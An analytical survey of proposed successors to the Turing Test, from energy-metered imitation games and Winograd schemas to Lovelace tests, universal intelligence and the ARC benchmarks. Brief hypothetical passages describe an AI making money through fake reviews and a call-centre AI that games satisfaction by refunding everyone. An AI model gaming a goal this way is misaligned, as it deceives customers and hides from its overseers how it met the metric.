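The meter's impracticality is part of Winchell's argument about the internet. He imagines dividing the internet into three sections, one for people, one for machines and one for both. He thinks this would be useful because people trust information more readily when they know it comes from their own group. Scientists rely on papers in *Nature*, for example, because of the journal's strict entry requirements. A developer training a model for a task that humans can't do might likewise want to filter out human data.

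Winchell says the pixel task could guard the machine-only section, and a section for quantum computers could require every visitor to factor a huge number in under five seconds. The human-only section is harder to guard because language models make the ordinary imitation game inadequate for keeping machines out. He argues that it would need the energy efficient version, which requires psychoergometers. These don't exist, and couldn't be used on everyone if they did. He concludes that a human-only internet isn't feasible, though he calls this a line of reasoning, not a proof.

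Both of his entry tests admit visitors who can do something that the others can't. Finding the pixel is evidence that a visitor is a machine, although a person could write a short program to find it. Failing to find it doesn't show that a visitor is human, because a machine can fail on purpose. A human-only section would need a task that people can do and machines can't, and the history of CAPTCHAs suggests that such tasks don't last.

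But the argument also assumes that the only way to recognise people online is by playing some version of the game. Winchell briefly considers replacing the energy meter with a device that measures consciousness, but his "gut take" is that no single measure would be easy to apply to everyone. Personhood credentials, however, don't depend on measuring the answers.

A forum that required them would admit only humans, but its members could still post text written by machines. If the aim is to exclude all such text, the conclusion that this isn't feasible seems right. For many purposes, though, limiting the number of accounts each person can run may be enough.

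### The finish line

Winchell also claims that counting energy gives the test a "measurable and practical finish line" that Turing's version lacked. A human has a limited amount of energy, so the judge can ask only a finite number of questions before that energy runs out, "e.g. the human dies".

Turing's version of the test can't go on forever either, because its judge is also mortal, and anyone running it can set a time limit, as Jones and Bergen did. Displaying the energy used doesn't end the game any sooner. An energy budget would, for instance if each witness had 6,000 joules and had to stop answering when they ran out. But the game's rules don't include a budget, and one would determine only when the judge had to stop, not whether the machine had passed.

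### Could humans always come out on top?

Near the end of the essay, Winchell suggests using the game to rank humans and machines by how they perform on a chosen set of questions. He asks whether there is any set on which humans would always come first, and whether mathematics makes this impossible to answer. His answer depends on what humans are and on how many questions there can be.

Humans may be Turing machines, meaning that an idealised computer with unlimited memory could do whatever a human mind does. If so, and if the list of questions is infinite and the players can compute for as long as they like, no general method can determine whether one player beats another on every question. Winchell says this follows from the halting problem, which is that no single program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

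He doesn't spell out the connection, but a simple example shows it. For any program, we can imagine a player who answers question number *n* correctly unless that program stops within *n* steps, and an opponent who always answers wrongly. The first player wins on every question only if the program never stops, so a method for deciding every such contest would also solve the halting problem.

The problem disappears if the list is finite and every player has a fixed budget. We can run each player until it answers or uses up its budget, record the results and rank the players. The ranking is partial because some players will tie or will each do better on different questions.

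The remaining possibility is that humans are "hypercomputational", able to do things that no Turing machine can. Winchell gives the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose as examples of people who have described minds this way. By definition, humans could then answer some set of questions that no machine could answer completely.

The reasoning is sound, but it has little bearing on an actual game. "Undecidable" means no single method works for all possible players, but deciding between two particular players may still be easy. People also live for a limited time, so only the finite case applies to them. There, we find out who is better by running the contest, and we can't infer anything from the result about a machine that someone builds the following year.

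Even hypercomputational humans would have no guaranteed advantage in a finite game. For any finite list of questions that have answers, a machine could store all the answers, like a small version of Block's lookup machine. Humans could be sure of an advantage only on an infinite list, which no judge could finish asking.

### Efficiency, intelligence and human worth

Winchell uses the five-digit sum in Turing's paper to show that quality and cost are different. A calculator answers at once, a person takes about 30 seconds, and a language model passes the question to a maths program and reports the result. All three get it right. Winchell asks why anyone would use a large, expensive and unpredictable model for arithmetic when a cheap calculator does it better.

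That is sensible advice about calculators, but it shows why efficiency can't be used as a measure of intelligence. The calculator uses the least energy of the three, and nobody thinks it is the most intelligent. A witness who uses very little energy may have found an elegant solution, remembered the answer or made a lucky guess. How efficiently a system learns new skills may be more informative, but the psychoergometer only measures the energy used to answer.

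Counting energy might help a judge catch Block's lookup machine, which its replies alone would not expose. If the meter included the energy used to maintain stored knowledge, as Winchell thinks it should, the machine's vast memory would give it an extremely high reading. The judge would learn that something was wrong, but not what, because a clever but wasteful machine could also have a high reading.

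As a response to environmental harm, the proposal has a similar problem. Winchell wants society to weigh the time that AI saves against its total resource use, but measuring the energy used for each answer doesn't show that total. Google's energy per prompt fell sharply between 2024 and 2025, while its electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025. A judge who saw only the energy per prompt would have missed that rise. Anyone worried about drought or household bills would do better to examine the water and power demands of particular data centres, and the forecasts that feed into electricity prices.

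Winchell expects some readers to find the idea dehumanising. If a machine can do a task with less energy than a person, his game might seem to imply that the machine should replace the person. He answers that the game is meant to identify the right tool for a job, but that "right is a loaded word". Some people already seek therapy from machines, and he grants that this may be the most energy-efficient choice. He doesn't try to put a value on being human, but he believes people will always want contact with other people, however much energy it takes.

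The reading therefore can't settle who should do the work, which is a sensible concession. He could also have pointed out that replacing people with machines doesn't save the energy people use, since a therapist who loses a client to a chatbot still needs food.

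## Replacement tests that set the machine a particular task

Winchell's game keeps Turing's conversation and adds an energy meter. Most of the other proposed successors drop the conversation and give the machine a task, such as building a dam, working out what a pronoun refers to or turning $100,000 into $1 million. Their proposers saw different faults in the Turing Test, and each chose a task to fix the one that bothered them most.

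Several of the tasks came out of a workshop of about 50 researchers in Austin, Texas, in January 2015, seven months after the contest in which Eugene Goostman posed as a teenager. Gary Marcus, one of the organisers, told Nautilus that everyone in the room thought the Turing Test "a poor goal for artificial intelligence". In Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus says the organisers first looked for a single replacement. They settled on a competition with several events because, he says, no single test can measure intelligence, just as none can measure athletic ability.

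### Tests that need a body

The typed messages in Turing's test hide the machine's body, which he thought was fair. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought they hid too much, because a machine that handles only text has learned words through other words, never through the things they refer to. In 1991 he proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a robot must talk and do everything else that people do with objects and other people. It passes if people can't tell its behaviour from a person's.

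No robot has passed Harnad's test, and failing it would prove little about a machine's intelligence. *Variations of the Turing Test* (2009) argues that the worst fault of AI research is defining intelligence by resemblance to humans. This fault is worse in Harnad's test than in Turing's, since an intelligent machine with wheels could fail because it cannot climb stairs.

The coffee test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires much less. A robot must enter a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, then work out which buttons to press. Nobody runs the test officially, and it has no rules about how many kitchens the robot must try or how much help it may get. A robot that has practised with one machine on one counter could make the coffee without being able to do the hard part, which is coping with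 an unfamiliar kitchen.

At the Austin workshop, Charles Ortiz of the speech-recognition company Nuance proposed a Construction Challenge with two tracks. In one, a robot builds a structure from a pile of parts, following written, spoken and illustrated instructions. In the other, it gets toy blocks and increasingly open-ended requests, such as building a house and then attaching a garage. Each track ends with the robot explaining what it did. Nautilus describes a version nicknamed "The IKEA Challenge", in which the robot also holds each piece in place while a human teammate turns the screw.

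Ortiz's standard was what children can do routinely, but neither article gives an exact pass mark. Scientific American rated the difficulty "science-fictional". Ortiz thought the test almost impossible to game unless someone posted online instructions for building everything ever built. That exception matters more than it seemed to, because later models learned from so much of the internet, though reading instructions doesn't teach a robot to grip a slippery block. The challenge seems never to have become a regular contest.

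In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) propose an "embodied Turing test", which a machine passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a living animal's. The machine can be a robot or a simulation, and its task depends on the species it imitates. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Perception and movement evolved over more than 500 million years, while abstract thought came very late. They infer from this that a machine with an animal's physical skills would be most of the way to human-level intelligence.

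They suggest comparing the machine with detailed recordings of real animals, which is wiser than asking people to judge. Zhang and colleagues' judges couldn't tell whether human eye movements belonged to the picture in front of them, and most people know no more about beavers than about eyes. Allowing simulations is riskier. Ortiz pointed out that in the real world an object may slip or a breeze may blow, and a simulated beaver might succeed only because simulated mud is easier to build with than real mud.

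In 2022, Zador and colleagues judged that no AI system was close to passing. They wanted researchers to begin with worms and flies and work up to primates. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Bing Brunton describes a model that combines a fruit fly's nervous system with the mechanics of its body. In January 2026, Brunton and collaborators were still developing it.

Robots can attempt parts of the human version. *AI or Human?* (2025) describes an "embodied verbal Turing Test" with a robot that could move around a room, recognise people and objects, hold a conversation and handle things. This test gives the machine in Turing's game a body, but it is far from requiring the robot to do everything a person can.

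### Common sense in a pronoun

Goostman got through its conversations by dodging questions. The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted questions that a machine couldn't dodge and that seemed to require understanding, so in 2010 he proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after an example by the AI researcher Terry Winograd. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes its history. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to create the challenge.

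Levesque's best-known question begins, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The machine must say what is too large. People answer "the trophy" at once, because an object doesn't fit when it is bigger than its container. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer to "the suitcase."

The pairing keeps simple tricks from working. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will choose the suitcase both times, so it gets one version right and the other wrong. The examiner picks one version of each pair at random, so this program would average 50%, the same as guessing. People score about 95%.

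The rules also exclude pairs that a machine could solve from the words alone. They rule out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant, and a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going "so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

The only Winograd Schema contest took place in 2016, with a $25,000 prize from Nuance and a pass mark of 90%. The qualifying round used 60 pronoun problems from ordinary writing, and the best of six systems scored 58%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance score on the original questions was 57.1%, in 2018. By May 2019 the best score was 72.5%, and by November it was 90.1%.

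The successful systems were language models trained on similar pronoun problems. Researchers paid online workers to write many of these problems, and one collection contains about 44,000.

Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the winners had not shown common sense. Some of the questions were flawed. In one, a tree falls through a roof in a storm and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, so a machine can choose "roof" without knowing anything about storms. Other researchers found 37 such questions among the 273 in the standard set.

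These flaws alone can't explain the result. A machine that solved all 37 by association and guessed on the other 236 would average about 155 correct answers, or 57%. That happens to be close to the 2018 score but is far below 90%. The later systems must have used much subtler patterns, real knowledge about things like trophies and suitcases, or both.

Kocijan and colleagues also cite experiments by Elazar and others, in which scores fell sharply after they tightened the scoring and corrected for flawed questions and for leaks from training data. But these experiments covered systems trained on labelled examples, not later models that learned without them. The scores don't settle whether a given model has common sense. Kocijan and colleagues' list of AI's everyday blunders dates from 2022, so it is a poor guide to current models.

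Several people had predicted the outcome. In 2011 the writer and cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the challenge would produce clever techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

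### Reasoning the way people do

Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2023), in *What Should Replace the Turing Test?*, object that Turing's game doesn't examine thinking at all. They would replace it with a narrower question, whether a program reasons the way humans do, and would treat the program as a participant in a psychology experiment.

The experiment begins with inferences that people judge differently from how they are judged in standard logic. From "It is cold or cloudy", people infer that it is possibly cold. Logicians call this invalid, because the statement would still be true on a cloudy day when cold weather was impossible. Conversely, if Ann is intelligent, it follows logically that she is intelligent or rich or both, but people reject this conclusion. A program fails if its answers to such problems differ significantly from people's.

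If the program answers as people do, the examiner asks it why. A humanlike explanation would be that nothing in the premise suggests Ann might be rich. Finally, the examiner reads the program's source code. The program passes if the code contains the main parts of programs already known to simulate human reasoning, including a fast, intuitive system and a slower one that can withdraw a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. It fails if the code works on quite different principles.

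Neural networks fit neither description. A language model's source code specifies how to multiply very large tables of numbers, and whatever reasoning the model does depends on those numbers. Johnson-Laird and Ragni call the verdict in such cases "equivocal" until another algorithm can explain how the program reasons. A language model could therefore answer every question perfectly and still get no result. Johnson-Laird and Ragni report no trial of their procedure on any model.

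Johnson-Laird and Ragni deserve credit for proposing to examine how the machine reaches its answers, which would have helped with the Winograd questions. But the examiner has to know how human reasoning works, and they rely on Johnson-Laird's own theory of mental models. They acknowledge that the mechanisms of human reasoning are controversial. A psychologist with a different theory would look for different mechanisms in the same program and might reach a different verdict.

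The questions about Ann are easier to defeat because the expected answers are in the paper, and a model trained on it could repeat them. The test would also fail a machine that reasoned more logically than people. That is fair if the question is whether the machine reasons like a human, but French's objection about seagulls applies again if the result is used to judge intelligence.

### Originality and the Lovelace tests

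In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, "has no pretensions to *originate* anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in 1950, recasting her objection as the question of whether a machine could take us by surprise.

In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci based the Lovelace Test on a remark by Ada Lovelace. A machine passes if it produces something by a process it could repeat, not by a hardware fault, and neither its designer nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so.

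*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the criticism that the original Lovelace Test, which a machine passes if its designer can't explain its output, is unbeatable. Anyone able to build the machine could eventually explain its output, if only by working out which data had led to it. Language models add to the opposite worry, that the test is too easy, because their developers usually can't explain how a model arrived at a particular sentence. Almost any chatbot might pass if the designer had a week to find an explanation, and perhaps none would if the designer had unlimited time, so the result depends on the deadline as much as on the machine's originality.

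Mark Riedl's version drops the explanation. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or painting, and sets conditions in ordinary language. His example is a love story with an alien abduction and a talking cat that helps save the world. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the result meets the conditions. The work doesn't have to be good, only within reach of an average unskilled person, and a referee can veto conditions that such a person couldn't meet.

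To compare machines, each evaluator sets a challenge with one condition, then one with two, then one with three, and so on until the machine fails. Suppose it first fails three evaluators at their fourth, sixth and eighth challenges. It has then passed three, five and seven challenges, an average of five. Riedl's formula instead averages the numbers of the failed challenges, which gives six. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes this method for requiring a massive amount of human work.

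Riedl wrote in 2014 that no existing story generator could pass, mainly because most needed someone to describe the story's world beforehand. A current chatbot can write the story about the cat in seconds. But Riedl set no score at which a machine counts as intelligent, so the natural next step would be to give people the same challenges and see how far they get.

*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) uses the name for a different experiment, in which 46 Polish participants with a background in cognitive or computer science tried to tell paintings by people from pictures by DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Under some conditions they did no better than chance, and they rated the machine's pictures as highly as the human ones.

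The judges set no conditions. Gajewska used pictures that OpenAI had already chosen to publish, then looked for human paintings to match them. The result shows that selected pictures can pass for human work, as in the imitation tests with captions, but it is little evidence of how well the machine would handle a difficult request.

### A test that asks for new knowledge

 Mappouras (2025), in *Turing Test 2.0*, asks the machine for knowledge that nobody gave it.

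Georgios Mappouras defines general intelligence as the ability to turn non-functional information, which a system holds but can't use, into functional information, which lets it do something. His example is Turing's wartime codebreaking. Turing knew how the German Enigma machine encrypted messages, but he had many messages he couldn't read quickly enough. Then he noticed that certain phrases, such as those in weather reports, kept recurring. They had been there all along, but now he could use them to break the code.

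A valid test sets a task that depends on some piece of information and follows three rules:

1. The system already holds the information in a form it can't use.
2. It doesn't already hold it in a form it can use.
3. Nobody gives it any other information during the test, except whether an attempt succeeded.

The system passes if it eventually succeeds and can then do the task consistently. Passing any one such test is enough to show general intelligence, but failing one doesn't rule it out.

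Mappouras tried this in 2025 with GPT-4o, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4. All four could explain where the hands of a clock point at half past six. But when he asked for a picture of such a clock, most results showed the hands near ten and two, as in most clock photographs online. The models could also describe a hexagon but kept drawing stop signs with eight sides when asked for six. With hints and corrections, ChatGPT sometimes drew a six-sided sign, but it failed again in a new chat. Mappouras concluded that the models didn't understand their own descriptions.

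That conclusion is stronger than the pictures support. A model may understand what a clock looks like and still be bad at drawing one, just as many people are bad at drawing bicycles. Mappouras also had to assume that the training data contained too few clocks at 6:30 to teach the models to draw them. He admits that a developer could add such pictures, and then a correct drawing would no longer count.

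An unsolved mathematical problem avoids this difficulty because its solution cannot be in the training data. According to Mind Matters' *Measuring Machine Intelligence Using Turing Test 2.0*, an account of an interview with Mappouras, a single undeniable breakthrough would be enough. The article gives a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example of strong evidence.

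### The 2026 discoveries

AI systems have since produced results of this kind. One claimed result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Trying every combination can take 2ⁿ attempts, about a million for 20 variables and a trillion for 40. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every method takes exponentially long in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) claims to disprove it.

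OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The manuscript and a version for the proof checker Lean are public, according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026). *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model reached the result independently.

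This fits Mappouras's rules much better than the clocks do. The solution wasn't in any textbook, and two companies' models reached the result independently, which makes a lucky guess unlikely.

His demand for a new ability is harder to apply. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the algorithm behind OpenAI's main theorem only does an exhaustive search when a puzzle has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large. The discovery therefore doesn't help anyone solve a real 3-SAT puzzle faster. But the model did prove something that nobody had been able to prove, and if that doesn't count as a new ability, much of the pure mathematics done by humans doesn't either.

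Anthropic describes such work in more detail in its report on another result, a new lower bound that an unreleased Claude model found while attempting the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, told the model to "take a real stab" at the problem. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's proofs. Sumner mostly contributed encouragement, such as "keep going".

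Encouragement contains no mathematics, so it hardly breaks Mappouras's third rule. After the discovery, the model downloaded 54 papers to check that its finding was new, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the work. The attempt did not settle the hypothesis, so the new bound is a smaller achievement than the example Mind Matters gave.

People chose the problems, built the systems and published the attempts that worked. This matters when judging how often a model can make discoveries, but it doesn't make a discovery less original. A doctoral student whose supervisor suggests the problem and rejects 650 bad ideas still gets credit for the proof. Because nobody knew how to solve these problems, the 2026 results are strong evidence against Lovelace's claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

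They are weaker evidence of general intelligence, because Mappouras's threshold is too low. In 1996, a theorem-proving program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about 60 years. EQP could only search for proofs in formal logic. If one piece of new knowledge were enough, EQP would also have had general intelligence, which hardly anyone believes. A test that looked for new knowledge in many unrelated subjects would be more convincing, and current models would have a much better chance of passing it than EQP would.

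### Tests that ask for useful work

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing Test with an "employment test". A machine would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share it could do acceptably would measure progress. To pass completely, it would have to do all of them, including plumbing and nursing. Nobody has run this as a single exam, which would be an enormous undertaking. Testers would also have to decide what counts as one job, since a machine may handle most of an accountant's tasks but not a meeting with an angry client.

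Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wanted a test of planning and action. *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (Shin, 2023) describes his "modern Turing test", in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million. It has to think of an original product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and put the product on sale. In June 2023 Suleyman expected a machine to pass within two years, but that deadline went by without a generally recognised pass.

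Money is easy to count, but it is a noisy measure of ability. Suppose that one venture in 50 makes a tenfold return mainly by luck. If 100 teams each gave an AI $100,000, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded mainly by luck, and we would hear about that team. Most competent people would also fail. A fairer test would give the same sum to many machines and many people, and compare all their results, including the bankruptcies.

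An AI might also make the million through fake reviews, which Suleyman wouldn't welcome, or because people were curious to buy something from a machine. An auditor could disallow the fake reviews but would find it hard to work out how many customers came for the novelty.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI Test. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The candidate, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work. For example, the candidate might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with regular feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

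The judge doesn't reveal the task in advance, so developers can't tune a model to it as they can to a published benchmark. Ng also hopes to reduce hype. He says that businesses claim to be close to AGI by using a low standard for it, which has misled students into avoiding some subjects and executives into poor investments. He would consider it a good outcome if every machine failed.

In his letter, he mentions a competition only as a possibility and reports no trial. Some companies have a financial reason to want an agreed test. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that requires an expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, so the panel will need some way to judge such a claim.

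Ng's test would be a better starting point than a chat, but one assignment isn't enough. A machine that could do 70% of computer-based jobs would have a 70% chance of passing a single assignment chosen at random, a 17% chance of passing five unrelated ones, and a less than 3% chance of passing ten. The panel would also need several professionals to do each assignment, because a single professional might do unusually poor work and set the standard too low. Even a perfect record would cover only jobs that can be done remotely, and not physical tasks such as making coffee.

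### When a machine takes another route

The Winograd questions failed as a test because their designers assumed that a machine would have to solve them the way people do. Kocijan and colleagues now warn against inferring from a task how a machine will solve it. Once examiners fix a task, developers can collect similar examples and train a system on whatever patterns work, so the system may succeed without the ability the task was meant to test.

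Asking for explanations might have helped. Ortiz and others suggested this in 2013, but the organisers of the Winograd challenge left explanations out because they had no clear way to score them. Later researchers found that models which chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right reason from a list. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the easiest tests to mark tend to be the least conclusive. A free-form interview would test understanding more deeply, but it would again rely on a fallible judge, which Levesque was trying to avoid.

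A machine that does a task by an unexpected method has still done the task. A program that reliably works out what pronouns refer to can improve a translation without understanding what a suitcase is, and a robot that puts up tents after a flood provides shelter whether or not it reasons as people do. Kocijan and colleagues agree that solving a well-made challenge is a real achievement, though they want more care about what it proves.

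This reply is strongest when the task itself is what we want done. A proof is still correct if the model found it after 650 failures. The reply is weaker when the task stands in for something else, as the trophy question did for common sense, because how the machine got its answer then determines what it will be able to do next. A call centre agent that keeps customers happy by refunding everyone will do well for a few days, but its employer will want to know about the refunds before giving it more calls.

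Examiners can check whether a machine understands a task by changing the task after the machine succeeds. Someone who understands why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase can also choose a bigger suitcase, load a van or notice that a quart of milk won't go into a pint bottle. A machine that has learned only how pronouns work in sentences like the one about the trophy will probably struggle with a task such as loading a van.

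## Scores and formulas for general ability

Changing the task is a good way to find out whether a machine understands what it did, but an examiner has time for only a few variations. In principle, we could test a machine on every possible task and add up the results. That would give a score instead of a pass or fail, and we could use it to compare a sparrow, a dog and an eight-year-old child, which the Turing Test can't do. A formula for such a score has existed since 2007, but nobody can calculate the score exactly, so researchers have also built cruder, usable measures.

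### A sum over every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI research and reduces them to one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that can act, such as a person, a rat or a program. An environment is whatever the agent deals with, such as a maze or a game of chess. On each turn, the agent observes something from the environment, receives a numerical reward and then chooses an action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, so an examiner can set any goal by deciding what earns a reward.

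They define the agent's universal intelligence as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment. Σ means that we add up the results for all of them, which includes every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
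- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8 and one of 5 bits has a weight of 1/32.

Suppose there are only two environments, both adapted from the paper. In the switching game, the agent has two buttons. After a free first press, it earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. The reward starts at 1/2 and halves every turn, so an agent that always switches collects 1 in total. In the slide game, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn. The reward for sliding is 16 times the reward for resting on the same turn. These rewards also halve every turn. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, while one that always climbs and slides collects 1/3.

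One agent, Switcher, always switches buttons, but it considers only the next reward and so never climbs the slide. Another, Planner, climbs the slide but presses the buttons at random, which earns it 1/2 on average.

| Agent | Switching game | Slide game | Score if switching takes 3 bits and the slide 5 | Score if switching takes 5 bits and the slide 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switcher | 1 | 1/16 | 0.127 | 0.039 |
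| Planner | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.073 | 0.057 |

In the first case, Switcher's score is 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 1/16, or about 0.127. Switcher beats Planner because it is better at the simpler game, which counts four times as much.

The last column shows why it matters which "reference machine", or idealised computer, runs the programs. An environment's complexity depends on which commands that computer has. If it has a built-in command for slides, the slide game may be the simpler one, and then Planner wins. Any such computer can imitate any other, so changing it adds at most a fixed number of bits to each description. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

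The score also can't be computed. There are infinitely many environments, and we can't reliably find the complexity of even one. To prove that a 50-bit program is the shortest description of an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those might still be running after a year, and because of the halting problem, no general method can determine which will finish. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by generating random environments and testing the agent in each. Legg and Veness tried to turn the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

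The preference for simple environments can also be disputed. Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so the formula has to favour some of them. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because intelligent people favour simple explanations. For example, people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection has some force, because an agent that copes well with our complicated world could score lower than one that excels at trivial games.

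Universal intelligence ranks agents without distinguishing people from machines. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling our own senses, and they think some learning programs might not score far below us.

They also leave out the resources an agent uses, which Winchell's energy meter would count. They argue that a rat able to learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. But their score depends on how quickly an agent learns from what it sees.

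### Learning from a few examples

In Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing*, the AI researcher François Chollet describes intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently when training has not prepared the learner for them. By this standard, GPT-4 showed little intelligence when it passed the bar exam, because it had probably seen many similar questions. Chollet estimated that machines were about 10,000 times less efficient than human brains. For instance, people can learn to recognise cats from one or two examples, while computers needed millions of pictures.

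In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark meant to measure this efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an example by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who made her own version of ARC, one pair shows a yellow square swapping places with the blue square below it, and another shows a red circle swapping places with a green one. The rule is to swap the top and bottom shapes, whatever they are. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Chollet called ARC "a game that you cannot practice for" because each puzzle has its own rule.

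The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has released two more versions. The table combines the history in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) with the December 2026 results in Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Version | What the solver does | Typical time for a person | Early AI result | Later AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from a few pairs of grids | 30 seconds | About 20% (2020) | 53.5% (2024) |
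| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Does the same, but with several rules or steps combined | 5 minutes | 24% (2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learns the rules and the goal of a game by playing it | 7 minutes | Below 1% (March 2026) | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the set-up (December 2026) |

The results for the first two versions come from competitions in which entrants had limited computing power.

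The gap between humans and machines on the first ARC benchmark lasted about five years, a very long time for an AI benchmark. Language models got much bigger in that time but did poorly because they couldn't adapt to puzzles unlike their training data. Programs improved in 2024, when researchers let them adjust to each puzzle during the test, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 followed. Chollet had told Communications of the ACM that language models were "100% about memorization" and had no intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3*, which he co-wrote, credits the newer reasoning models with some ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

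However, the scores may exaggerate the progress. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) notes that entrants had tested programs on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles about 10,000 times in four years, which gave them many chances to learn what worked on those puzzles. In 2020, the best single program solved only about 20% of the puzzles, but the competing programs together solved 49%. The top three scores in 2024 averaged 44.5%, so a combination of the best parts of the 2020 programs might have done as well.

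Machines can also be trained specifically for ARC. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful ones, repeating this millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, deliberately or not. In one test, it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's notes called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that its training included ARC material, though the test didn't measure how much that raised its score.

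ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult for AI systems for less than two years. The winning score in the offline contest rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports the 2026 score. Four teams exceeded 85%. The contest allows no internet access, so they couldn't have sent the puzzles to a large commercial model.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) explains how another entry worked. Several copies of an openly available model wrote and tested small programs for transforming the grids, while another part of the system inspected and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics chips. If it had to work through the contest's 240 hidden puzzles in that time, it averaged three minutes on each, compared with five for a person.

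In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. They say this was over 5,000 times cheaper than 2025 systems with similar scores, which would mean those systems cost at least 17 cents a puzzle.

### Games without instructions

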